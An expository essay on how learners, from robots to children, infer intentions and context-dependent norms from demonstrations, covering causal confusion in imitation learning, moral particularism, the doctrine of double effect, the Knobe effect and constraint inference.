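A learner can see all the relevant facts and still not know which to use. Bensch and Hellström, in *On Ambiguity in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, describe a teacher who steers a robot towards a green ball and makes it grip the ball. The room contains red, blue and green balls and cubes. The teacher wants the robot to collect balls of any colour, but the demonstration is equally consistent with collecting green objects, only green balls, or everything in the room.

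The teacher might want any combination of the six kinds of object, which makes 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible intentions if she wants at least one kind. The demonstration rules out the 31 combinations that don't include green balls, so 32 remain. If the robot could also detect a property with four possible values, such as size, there would be 24 kinds of object and 16,777,215 possible intentions before the first demonstration.

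Showing the robot a ball of each colour would reduce the 32 possibilities to eight. All eight include every ball, but they differ in which cubes they include. The teacher can't reduce this number by gripping more balls, because gripping a ball is consistent with wanting cubes too. Bensch and Hellström point out that demonstrations of the wanted behaviour remove only the intentions that are too narrow. To rule out cubes, the robot needs other information or an assumption.

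The robot can assume that each property either must have one particular value or doesn't matter. This cuts the original 63 intentions to 12, and the green ball leaves only four. But the robot can then no longer represent "a blue or green ball". Another possible assumption is that the teacher picks at random from the kinds of object she wants. Each ball she grips is then twice as likely if she wants only balls as if she wants everything, so three balls multiply the odds of "any ball" over "any object" by eight. If she gripped whatever was nearest, this conclusion would be too strong.

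In *Learning from Ambiguous Demonstrations with Self-Explanation Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Zha, Guan and Kambhampati (2024) reduced the possible interpretations of a demonstration by giving the robot a vocabulary of relations between objects. In their example, a person pushes a ring into a blue area and a block into a yellow one, and might care about the colours of the areas or about their positions. The robot's vocabulary for this task had ten statements, such as "ring at blue" and "ring at L1", where L1 is a fixed position.

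The robot then practised the task in simulated trials where the colours could swap places. A neural network compared successful and failed attempts to estimate how much each statement mattered, and these estimates guided further practice. The network learned to give more weight to colours than to positions. Robots guided by it generally learned faster and more reliably than robots that practised without it, although it made little difference for one learning method on the simplest task.

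At one point, two versions of the system gave different answers about whether the colour or the position of the ring's target area mattered more. Both answers led to the same push, because the block was already in place and only one area was free. This kind of ambiguity is harmless in that trial, but the two answers could lead to different pushes in the next one if the colours are swapped.

The vocabulary made the problem smaller, but the reward for completing the task also gave the robot information that was missing from the demonstration. Zha and colleagues also assumed that experts had supplied the statements and a way to check whether each one was true. The teacher could have saved the robot some practice by telling it that colour mattered.

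### Braking because the brake light is on

Features that always occur together are particularly hard to tell apart. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup is always next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. It would then succeed in every training scene but reach to the wrong place when someone moves the bowl.

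*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a worse case, in which the learner mistakes an effect of the demonstrator's action for its cause. A neural network learns to drive from recordings that show the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, instead of when there is a pedestrian ahead.

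This rule fits the recordings well. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second and the driver brakes for two seconds at a time. If the light comes on one frame after she presses the pedal, it is already on in 19 of the 20 frames in which she is braking. The rule also predicts her actions in recordings the network wasn't trained on. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network doesn't brake until the light comes on. A network that couldn't see the dashboard would drive better, despite having less information, because it couldn't learn this rule.

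De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They gave one set of networks an extra input showing the previous action, which in the games was a small number on the screen. The other networks received either the original game or random noise in place of the extra input. Both sets learned to predict the expert's actions almost perfectly, but the networks given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform well or never performed well. In Pong, they played worse than the other networks even though they predicted the expert's actions better.

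The researchers found the same pattern in earlier results from a driving simulator. A network that was given the car's past positions predicted the driver's actions better than one that wasn't. But when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other network did and had nearly twice as many collisions.

To solve the problem, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act on any subset of its inputs by repeatedly hiding random selections of them during training. They then looked for the subset that contained the real causes of the expert's actions, either by letting the network play with different subsets and recording its scores, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the subsets disagreed most. In Pong, they had compressed each image into 30 numbers, giving more than a billion subsets. Instead of testing them all, they tested some and used the results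 to estimate how much each number helped.

Letting the network play identified the correct inputs within tens of attempts in the two control tasks. In Pong and one other game, it raised performance to that of a network that had never seen the previous action. Asking the expert also worked in the control tasks, but not in the Atari games. The method needs each input to represent a separate fact, and it performed worse when the researchers mixed the inputs together. De Haan and colleagues also added the misleading input themselves and left more realistic tasks for future work.

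Both versions of the remedy use information that isn't in the demonstrations. In the recordings, braking for the light and braking for pedestrians look almost the same, so the learner has to try both rules and compare their scores, or ask an expert. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a method that needs neither an expert nor a score because it varies the starting conditions instead. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the person looked while demonstrating. If the driver was watching a pedestrian, her gaze is evidence that the dashboard light wasn't her reason for braking.

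Researchers who already know which input is misleading can use a simpler method. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on learners that repeat the demonstrator's previous action and corrects them using only recordings.

According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), some researchers attribute these failures to feedback rather than causal confusion, meaning that the learner's actions take it into situations the demonstrations didn't cover. The paper concludes that the problem remains, whatever it is called. Researchers have fixed particular cases, but no specialised fix has been shown to work on another case. Asking an expert for corrections while the robot acts is a more general solution, but it is expensive.

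### Do large robot models still take shortcuts?

Vision-language-action models learn from far more varied data than de Haan and colleagues' networks, and they receive an instruction, so they shouldn't have to guess the task from the scene. But studies from 2025 and 2026 found that these models often rely on incidental features.

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces the problem to large datasets assembled from many smaller ones, which each have little variety and differ greatly from one another. Suppose one laboratory films from the left of the table as robots clear cups, and another films from the right as they pour tea. A model trained on both can select the right task from the camera angle without learning what "clear" and "pour" mean. Adding data from a third laboratory with its own angle and task would enlarge the dataset without correcting this.

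*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes models that use visual cues instead of the instruction. They succeed in familiar scenes, but they may follow a cue that conflicts with the instruction. The researchers blocked the flow of information between parts of the models to see where this happened. Visual cues pushed the models towards the wrong task in the early layers, and only some models corrected the error in later ones. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports that in several earlier studies, models carried out familiar tasks even when the instruction was changed or missing.

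A robot can also use an instruction as a shortcut. If it has often heard "pick up the cup" when the cup was on the left, it may reach left even after someone has moved the cup. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) examined three related robot models built on the same vision-language model. The original model shifted its attention towards an object that had moved, but only one of the three robot models did.

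Some training methods reduce the problem. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) altered the appearance of recorded scenes and trained a model to predict what would happen next in a form that left out those alterations. The model succeeded in 69.1% of attempts on LIBERO-Plus, which they used to test how well it coped with visual changes, compared with 57.7% for the best competing method.

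*PerturBot* (2026) points out that a model's success rate may rise just because the model is using a shortcut more consistently. The paper proposes measuring whether the model's actions stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes, and whether they change when relevant evidence does. At the tea table, a robot that is clearing up should carry on if someone changes the tablecloth, but stop if someone brings a fresh pot of tea.

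## How context changes the moral meaning of an action

People also separate relevant details from irrelevant ones when they judge whether someone has done wrong. The colour of a bag rarely affects whether a person may take it, but who owns it nearly always does.

Suppose a woman lifts a bag from the back of a café chair and carries it outside. The bag belongs to a stranger who hasn't agreed to her taking it. She knows that, and she means to keep the bag, so she is stealing it. Each row of the table changes one of these facts but not her movements.

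| What changes | New version | What she is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The bag is hers | Leaving with her own bag |
| Consent | The owner has said she can have it | Accepting a gift |
| Role | She is a police officer with the power to seize it | Collecting evidence |
| Knowledge | She thinks it is her own identical bag | Making a mistake |
| Purpose | She wants the medicine inside for the owner, who has collapsed on the pavement | Helping him |

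In real life, these facts often change together. An officer who seizes a bag usually differs from a thief in both role and purpose.

If the woman takes the bag by mistake, the owner has still lost it, and the woman should return it when she finds out. Her false belief mainly affects how much blame she deserves. In a 2007 experiment by Liane Young and colleagues, people read about Grace, who gives a friend a white powder. Most condemned Grace when she thought the powder was poison but it was sugar, and most excused her when she thought it was sugar but it was poison and her friend died.

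Consent depends on someone else's state of mind. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, note that moral judgements take account of what both the agent and the person affected think and feel. A customer at the next table cannot see what the woman believes or what the owner has agreed to.

### When a reason changes sides

These facts can also change each other's importance. Borrowing a book from someone normally gives you a reason to return it to them. But in an example from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, you discover that the lender stole the book from a library. Dancy thinks you then have no reason to return it to the lender, not just a weak reason that the library's claim outweighs.

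He calls the general idea holism about reasons. A fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or may count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* illustrates this with a reason for belief. If something looks red to you, that is usually a reason to think it is red. But if you believe that a drug is making blue things look red to you and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to think it is blue. Moral reasons may work the same way. It is usually good to be considerate, but wiping a torturer's brow while he works is no better for being considerate.

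Philosophers have names for the ways context can affect a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark. An appreciative audience is an enabler, because without one the humour would be no reason to make the remark. The remark's offensiveness may be a defeater, which cancels the reason. An unduly sombre mood is an intensifier, because it makes the humour a stronger reason.

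Dancy used holism to argue for particularism, the view that moral thought doesn't depend on a supply of general principles. He opposed both rigid rules, such as "never break a promise", and W. D. Ross's 1930 view that a promise can give way to a more important duty but always counts for something. Against Ross, Dancy asks what happens if you promise not to keep your next three promises. Chappell (2005) points out in *Ethics without Principles* that particularism has to mean more than that circumstances alter cases, since almost everyone accepts that.

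### Principles with conditions attached

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge replied that a principle can include the conditions under which a reason counts. *Principled Ethics*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of their 2006 book, discusses a theory they invented to show this. In the theory, the pleasure an action would give is a reason to do it if and only if the pleasure isn't sadistic. Pain always counts against an action, and the right action is the one with the best balance of reasons. The theory is holist because pleasure is a reason in some cases and not in others, but it is also a short list of principles.

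The reviewer doubts that this theory is holist in any interesting way. One could rewrite it to say that only non-sadistic pleasure is a reason, and that it always counts in favour. The two versions imply the same verdict on every action. Dancy would object because he distinguishes a reason from the conditions that enable it. For example, the fact that nobody forced you to make a promise enables the promise to be a reason to act, but is not itself a reason to keep it.

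That distinction seems right, but it doesn't show that principles are impossible. A principle about promises could list duress as a defeater without treating the absence of duress as a reason to keep the promise. It is harder to tell whether such a list would ever end. Dancy believes there is no limit to the properties that can matter, and another particularist, Margaret Little, says even shoelace colour can matter in the right story.

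Particularists hold that context can change whether a feature of an action counts for or against it. In *Turning on Default Reasons*, McKeever and Ridge (2007) argue that this view makes pain and shoelace colour too much alike. Particularists had tried to distinguish the two by saying that some reasons "arrive switched on", so that pain counts against an action unless something switches it off, while shoelace colour is irrelevant unless something switches it on. McKeever and Ridge reply that the same case can be described either way. For example, pleasure could be switched on until sadism switches it off, or switched off until the absence of sadism switches it on.

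Some considerations may have no exceptions. Roger Crisp suggests in *Ethics without reasons?* that causing a non-rational being to suffer always counts against an action. Holism could still be true of many other reasons, but even one principle without exceptions would give a learner a starting point.

### Learning right and wrong from cases

Suppose a child is learning when people may take a bag, and the only relevant facts are the five in the table, each with two possible values. If each fact always counts for the same amount, the child has to learn five weights and the total needed for taking the bag to be right. The five facts can combine in 32 ways. If any combination could be an exception, there are about 4.3 billion ways of sorting the combinations into right and wrong, and even after learning the answer for 31 of them, the child could not be certain about the last.

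Particularists think people can still learn from past cases. In Dancy's account, past cases show what to look out for, so someone who has seen that consent mattered once should check whether it matters now, but may not conclude that it must. Dancy compares this with learning the word "and", which people use competently in "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher" without having one core meaning in mind.

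This is sensible advice for someone who already has some judgement, but it doesn't explain how they acquired it. A child who has only seen people scolded for taking things without asking has to realise that a medical emergency is different. McKeever and Ridge argue that a person can reliably judge new cases only if reasons and their conditions follow a finite pattern, which the person grasps at least implicitly. Their critics reply that moral skill may be less reliable than that. A wise person could cope with most situations and still fail in a completely unfamiliar one, so the skill need not depend on a complete set of principles without exceptions.

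Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2017) suggest that people could learn from few cases by starting with abstract principles about how to take other people's interests into account, then inferring how much weight each principle has. This leaves much less to learn. But if the principles don't cover ownership, for example, a learner may have to explain people's reactions to theft as concern for the owner's happiness.

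### Two bombers

The woman who takes the bag for its medicine seems to act rightly because she wants to help. The doctrine of double effect defines the role of purpose more precisely by distinguishing harm someone intends, for its own sake or as a means, from harm they foresee as a side effect.

In the standard example, one pilot bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the explosion will kill civilians nearby. Another bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale. The two attacks kill the same number of people, and the deaths are equally certain. Many people think only the first attack is morally permissible.

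The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a traditional version with four conditions. The action must not be wrong in itself. The person must intend only the good effect. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one. There must be a serious enough reason to allow the harm. Many defenders also require people to minimise the harm, even if that leaves them somewhat worse off, so the first pilot can't excuse careless bombing by saying he didn't intend any deaths.

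Anscombe drew a similar distinction when she protested Oxford's honorary degree for President Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombings of Japan. *Intention and Wrongdoing* (Cambridge University Press, 2022) quotes her as saying that attacks on military targets are not necessarily murder, even if the attackers know that innocent people will die. This fits her view of the man at the pump, who knew about the poison but didn't intend to kill.

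Deciding which effects are part of a plan can be difficult. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined a terror bomber who says he only needs the civilians to appear dead until the war is over, and would be delighted if they could then come back to life. Taken literally, his plan doesn't require their deaths, but few people would accept this as a defence. Defenders of double effect have to explain why some harms are too close to the means to count as side effects, but they haven't agreed how.

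### Is the action wrong, or only the person?

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought the doctrine of double effect confused the question of whether an act is permissible with the question of whether the person doing it is bad. Suppose a dying patient is in severe pain and wants the only drug that will relieve it, which will also kill the patient. The doctor hates this patient and gives the drug with pleasure. Thomson concluded that the doctor is a bad person but may still give the drug, because it would be absurd to make the patient wait for a doctor with better intentions.

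T. M. Scanlon developed this argument in his part of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. He imagines a commander asking the prime minister whether a planned raid on a munitions factory is permissible. The raid will also kill civilians and weaken support for the war. To answer, the prime minister would ask about the factory's military importance and the number of deaths, not which of these results the commander will be aiming for.

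In Scanlon's view, terror bombing is wrong because killing civilians is not a military objective that could justify the deaths. A pilot who thinks otherwise has reasoned badly, but his reasoning is not what makes the bombing wrong. Scanlon says the same about a doctor who withholds medicine from one patient so that the patient's organs can save five others. The doctor has a duty to treat the patient, and other people's need for organs is not an exception to it. If there is too little medicine for everyone, the doctor may give it to five patients who need less of it, because their need for treatment is an exception to that duty.

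On Scanlon's account, the owner's collapse in the bag example justifies taking the medicine, whatever the woman's purpose. She still acts permissibly if she brings it to him only because she hopes for a reward, though he may feel differently about her when he learns her motive. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, points out that Scanlon separates an act's meaning from both its permissibility and the blame it deserves.

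Scanlon accepts that intentions sometimes affect what a person may do. If someone tells a friend their plans for an election campaign, the friend shouldn't keep listening while secretly intending to stand for the same post. But Scanlon attributes the wrong to the false impression, without which the candidate wouldn't have agreed to share the plans.

Defenders of double effect have several replies. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that Thomson's objection misunderstands the doctrine, and distinguishes a type of action from a particular instance of it. A defender could then say that giving the drug is permissible because a doctor could do it solely to relieve pain, even if this doctor has another motive. Similarly, the prime minister might approve the raid without approving of a commander who carries it out to kill civilians. McMahan (2009), in *Intention,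 Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, adds that many moral beliefs that have lasted across times and cultures seem to assume that intention affects permissibility. That is some evidence for the doctrine, although Scanlon aims to explain why such beliefs are tempting even if they are mistaken.

Whichever side is right, an observer has a practical reason to find out what the pilots intend. If the civilians leave before the raid, the first pilot will still bomb the factory, while the second will look for them somewhere else.

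### How people might parse a moral scene

Trolley problems are the usual way to test whether ordinary people follow something like double effect. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. In one version, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a man in front of it. Many people accept turning the trolley but reject pushing the man, although one person dies and five are saved in both cases.

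John Mikhail, a law professor at Georgetown University, thinks people reach these verdicts by unconsciously turning the story into a structured description, much as they work out the grammar of a sentence. They put the events in order and identify which caused which. They classify the effects as good or bad, then infer which ones the person intended. Next, they identify morally significant acts such as battery, which is touching someone harmfully without their consent. They apply rules, including a version of double effect, only after completing this description.

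He draws the result as a tree, adapting diagrams from Goldman's theory of action. The trunk contains the person's means and ends, and side effects branch off it. When the bystander turns the trolley, the trunk runs from throwing the switch to saving the five, and hitting the man is on a branch. When the bystander pushes the man, the battery is on the trunk because it is how the bystander saves the five.

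Trolley stories rarely mention what the bystander intends, so people have to infer it. A bystander who turns the trolley onto one person could be trying to save five others, or to kill an enemy who happens to be on the side track. Mikhail proposed that people assume others intend the good effects of their actions unless there is evidence otherwise. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), in *Presumed Innocent?*, compare this assumption to the presumption of innocence in law. They criticise many theories of moral judgement for ignoring the problem or assuming a solution without testing it.

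### What would the person have done otherwise?

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents a computational model of inferring intention, based on inverse planning. The model lists an agent's options, the likely effects of each, and how much the agent values those effects, then finds the best plan. To decide whether the agent intended an effect, the model removes that effect and finds the best plan again. The effect counts as intended if the plan changes, and as a side effect if it doesn't.

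Suppose each life is worth one point and throwing the switch takes a tiny amount of effort. If the five people were not on the main track, the bystander wouldn't throw the switch, so saving them is intended. If the man were not on the side track, the bystander would still throw the switch, so hitting him is a side effect.

The results differ if the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley will kill them unless the man's body stops it. Throwing the switch would not save the five without the collision, so the bystander intends to hit him. But the plan would work just as well if he survived, so the model classifies his death as unintended. Bennett's bomber could use the same defence. The model therefore makes the problem of closeness precise but does not solve it. If people object to intending to hit someone, the model still explains why those in Mikhail's research judged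 the loop case less permissible than the ordinary side track. Scanlon, following Thomson, thought it was permissible to turn the trolley in both cases.

An observer usually doesn't know what the agent values, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used Bayes' rule to infer intentions, desires and norms together. Someone who turns a trolley away from their brother and onto two strangers may believe that people should put their families first. If they instead turn it away from two strangers and onto their brother, they may value all lives equally, or they may have been waiting for a chance to kill him.

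To predict whether people would find an action permissible, the researchers added two weighted scores. The first, with a weight of 0.8, falls as the probability that the agent intended harm rises. The second, with a weight of 0.2, rises with the number of lives saved minus the number lost. For example, if the bystander saves five people by killing one, and there is a 10% chance that the bystander intended harm, the scores are about 0.80 and 0.77. The predicted permissibility is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 79%. If the bystander kills five to save one, and the chance of intended harm is 60%, the predicted permissibility is about 13%. The 10% and 60% chances are invented for illustration.

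They tested the model with 100 online participants, who read about a man called Hank throwing a switch. The 11 versions varied the number of people on each track and whether one of them was Hank's brother. Participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill those on the side track, whether he did it in order to save those on the main track, and whether he probably valued all lives equally.

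Participants always found an intention to save more likely than an intention to kill. They were most suspicious when Hank saved no more lives than he took, or when he killed his brother. The correlation between the model's predictions and the average answers was 0.97, but the researchers chose the model's settings to fit these answers, and averages can hide disagreement. The experiment also used only the simple side track, so it didn't test the model's more distinctive predictions about plans with several steps. Participants judged whether Hank's action was permissible before they judged his intention, so someone who had just called it wrong might have been more willing to say that he meant to kill.

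### The chairman who didn't care

The philosopher Joshua Knobe found evidence for this reverse influence in 2003, when he asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read a short story. In it, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. Of the people who read this story, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally.

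Other people read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". The chairman again says he doesn't care, and the programme improves the environment. Only 23% of these readers said he helped it intentionally.

The result, now known as the Knobe effect or side-effect effect, is unusually robust. *Many Labs 2*, a 2018 project that repeated 28 psychology studies in laboratories around the world, replicated it with nearly 8,000 participants, but the effect is hard to explain.

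Knobe thinks that moral judgement is part of how people ordinarily decide whether an action is intentional. Others think it distorts people's answers, because those who want to blame the chairman exaggerate how deliberate the harm was. A third explanation is that people may avoid saying he didn't harm the environment intentionally because it sounds like an excuse, even if they think it is literally true.

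The blame explanation doesn't easily account for some later results. Young and colleagues found the same pattern in people with damage to a part of the brain involved in emotional responses, so strong feelings of blame may not be necessary. In a version by Knobe, a businessman in Nazi Germany makes a change that violates a racist law, and doesn't care that it does. People tended to say he violated the law intentionally, though they presumably approved of the result. If the change complied with the law, they tended to say he didn't comply intentionally.

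The philosopher Edouard Machery found a similar result without any moral issue. A thirsty man orders the largest smoothie, which comes in a free commemorative cup in one version of the story and costs an extra dollar in another. He doesn't care about the cup or the extra dollar. In the study, 95% of people said he paid the extra dollar intentionally, but only 45% said he got the cup intentionally. Machery suggests that people see the dollar, like the environmental harm, as a drawback that someone accepts to get what they want. Critics object that the man has to pay to get his drink, whereas the environmental harm does nothing to increase profits.

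Norms might also make the difference because breaking one reveals something about what a person cares about. Suppose half of all chairmen care about the environment, and that 90% of those who don't care would start the harmful programme, compared with 30% of those who do. When a chairman starts it, the probability that he doesn't care rises from 50% to 75%. Nearly every chairman would start a profitable programme that helped the environment, so starting one reveals little about him. This is a good reason to pay attention to norms when inferring what someone wants. But it can't fully explain Knobe's result, because his chairman says in both stories that he doesn't care about the environment. People may treat broken norms as revealing out of habit, even when they already know what the person thinks.

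The effect could be a problem for the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who turns a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. People may be more inclined to say that this person intended the workman's death than if the trolley had been turned to save five people, although the death does nothing to save the flower. If people call a harm intended because they already think it was wrong to cause it, the intention can't also be their reason for thinking it was wrong.

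But people can call an action intentional without thinking that the person was trying to bring about the result. Scanlon notes that "intentionally" often means only that someone knew what they were doing, whereas asking about a person's intention means asking why they did it. The chairman knowingly harmed the environment, but he did it for profit. Double effect depends on why the person acted, so Knobe's original question doesn't test it directly.

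It may also be rational to suspect that the person who saved the flower wanted the workman dead, since very few people value a flower more than a life. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model would infer this from the choice alone, without a prior judgement about whether the choice was wrong. To test whether moral judgement has its own influence, researchers would need to compare people who agree about what the person wanted but disagree about whether the action was wrong.

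## Learning context-dependent norms from behaviour

Visitors pick up many of a household's rules without anyone stating them. If residents keep walking around a room they could cut through, a visitor will suspect that the room is off limits. A robot can infer prohibitions in the same way if it knows what people would probably do without them.

### The route nobody takes

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a method. They took the reward function as given, for example by assuming that people favour short routes, and inferred constraints, which are states, actions or features that the demonstrator has to avoid. Without constraints, the probability of each route is proportional to exp(β × reward), which is the noisy-rational rule applied to whole routes. A constraint rules out some routes and shares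 out their probability among the rest. The most likely constraint is the one that rules out the routes with the highest total probability without ruling out any that people took.

Suppose a robot watches someone carry laundry across a house. The short route goes through a bathroom and has a reward of −2, the long route goes along a corridor and has a reward of −4, and β is 1. If nothing forbids the bathroom route, the probability of taking the corridor is:

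exp(−4) / (exp(−2) + exp(−4)) ≈ 0.119

If there is a ban, the corridor is the only route left, so the probability of taking it is 1. Scobee and Sastry treated all constraints as equally likely beforehand, but most rooms are not off limits, so I assume a 10% prior probability of a ban. After one detour, the probability of a ban is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.119), or about 48%, where 0.119 is the probability of a detour without a ban. After a second detour, it is about 89%.

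As in the maze experiment, the detour is informative because a shorter route was available. If the bathroom route were the longer one, with a reward of −6, a trip along the corridor would raise the probability of a ban only from 10% to 11%. Scobee and Sastry found the same effect in a simulated grid. Their method identified several bans from 100 demonstrations but missed one on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the agents were heading right and would hardly ever have made that move even if it were allowed.

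A learner could also infer too many bans, since forbidding everything that nobody happened to do would fit the demonstrations best. The method therefore adds one ban at a time and stops when another ban would improve the fit too little. Scobee and Sastry first learned how people crossed a clear floor, then tried the method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the same floor. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three empty places as forbidden.

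The method doesn't distinguish a norm from an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry's examples of constraints include both a speed limit and an engine too weak to accelerate faster. The robot can't tell from detours alone whether the bathroom is private or its door is locked. Knowing what the room physically allows would help, because a norm becomes a more likely explanation if the door opens and the floor is dry. The person might also just dislike the bathroom. Someone who would give up four points to avoid it takes the corridor 88% of the time, so two detours barely distinguish dislike from a ban.

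### When the bathroom is empty

In most homes, people may walk through a bathroom when it is empty but not when someone is using it. Suppose a robot learning this rule records which route people take but not whether anyone was in the bathroom. After five detours around the bathroom, it assigns a ban on walking through a probability close to one. If someone then walks through the empty bathroom, the robot rules out a ban altogether, because that trip has zero probability under an absolute ban. It may later walk in on someone.

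Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method requires every demonstration to respect the rule, and suggest relaxing this requirement. A learner could assume, for example, that people break a ban one time in twenty. After five detours and one short trip, it would still be 99.5% sure that the ban existed. But this only helps with occasional lapses. If the learner pooled five detours around an occupied bathroom with five short trips through an empty one, it would be 99.8% sure that there was no ban.

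A learner that treats the two situations separately doesn't have this problem. Each detour around an occupied bathroom raises the probability of a ban on entering occupied bathrooms, as in the first calculation. Trips through the empty bathroom don't change that probability, because people would take them equally often with or without the ban.

Sometimes the person carrying the laundry can't tell whether the bathroom is occupied. A cautious person might then take the corridor when a bolder one would not, even though both accept the same rule. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to actions with uncertain outcomes, and estimates the demonstrator's tolerance for risk along with the constraints.

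### Norms that switch on and off

The robot could add "occupied" to its description of the state, but the number of states soon becomes unmanageable if it does this for every fact that might matter. Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, proposed keeping the context separate. Their method, CNIRL, has one reward function for the task, R₀, and another for each norm. A small neural network, φ, decides how much each of them counts in state s and context c:

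R(s; c) = φ₀(s, c) R₀(s) + φ₁(s, c) R₁(s) + φ₂(s, c) R₂(s) + …

The weights add up to one. In the laundry example, a privacy norm might have a weight near zero when the bathroom is empty and a large one when it is occupied. CNIRL learns the reward functions and the network together by adjusting both to make the demonstrated actions more probable.

Guo and colleagues tested CNIRL with a simulated waiter crossing a room of 225 squares to reach the kitchen. On the way, the waiter should serve guests who want something and avoid disturbing the others. With ten guests, each of whom either wants something or doesn't, there are 1,024 possible contexts. Combining these with the waiter's position would give 230,400 states, whereas CNIRL plans over the 225 squares once for each reward function. After training on 500 demonstrations, the waiter behaved much like the demonstrator.

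In a harder test, a supply car followed a marathon runner and had to visit a supply point only if the runner stopped there for a break. With five supply points, CNIRL learned to help while rarely getting in the way. Bayesian IRL, the method Baltazar used in the recycling game, helped less often and did not learn to tell when the runner needed help.

The saving depends on assuming that the robot's actions don't affect the context. This is doubtful for the bathroom, since a knock on the door may bring the person out. The demonstrators were computer programs that always followed the norms, and the learner received each guest's or runner's needs as input. In a real house, the robot would have to work out for itself which facts mattered.

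A learner would also have to act before it had seen enough to be sure. Vasanth Sarathy, Matthias Scheutz and Bertram Malle addressed this in *Learning behavioral norms in uncertain and changing contexts* (2017). As Guo and colleagues note, they related norms to contexts using Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets a learner leave some of its belief uncommitted. Suppose a visitor to a library gets a hint, which she considers 60% reliable, that phones are forbidden. She puts 0.6 of her belief on "forbidden" and leaves 0.4 open, so her belief in a ban lies between 0.6 and 1. If an equally reliable hint then suggests that phones are allowed, the range becomes 0.375 to 0.625. A visitor with no information has a range from 0 to 1. An ordinary probability could be 50% for both the visitor with conflicting hints and the visitor with none, but only the first has reason to suspect that the rule differs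 between, say, the reading room and the lobby.

### Possible but inappropriate

A robot could start with general knowledge of what people consider appropriate instead of learning every norm from demonstrations. *Learning to Act Properly* (2018) was an early attempt to supply this knowledge. Chuang, Li and colleagues collected labels for objects in photographs that covered sitting, running and grasping. The labels distinguished actions that were physically impossible from those that were possible but socially inappropriate. For example, you can physically sit in an empty chair at a stranger's table, but it may be inappropriate. People also explained why an action was a bad idea and what would probably happen if someone did it. The researchers trained a neural network that passed information between the objects in a scene, so that its output for a chair could depend on what was around it.

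Vision-language models can draw on far more general knowledge, but they may not apply it. *EgoNormia* (2025), by Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, tests models on 1,853 multiple-choice questions about how to behave in situations filmed from a first-person view. The best model available in early 2025 answered about 54% correctly, compared with 92% for people.

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested in *NormAct* whether models follow norms that nobody mentions. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro ordinary goals in 550 simulated scenes, each with an acceptable and an unacceptable way to reach the goal. The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. They avoided private rooms 0.7% of the time without guidance and 71.3% of the time when the instructions stated the rule.

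To find out what was missing, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help:

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Followed the norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% |
| A description of the relevant facts in the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% |

Describing the facts worked almost as well as stating the rule, so the model seems to have learned most of the norms but failed to detect that they applied. The general norms may have helped so little because nobody checked whether the five returned by the database were relevant.

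### Safe in one scene and dangerous in another

The same problem arises with physical danger. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024) introduced a benchmark in which the safety of a request depends on the accompanying picture. In one pair of examples, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains. One picture shows a rail yard from above, and the other was taken from the track.

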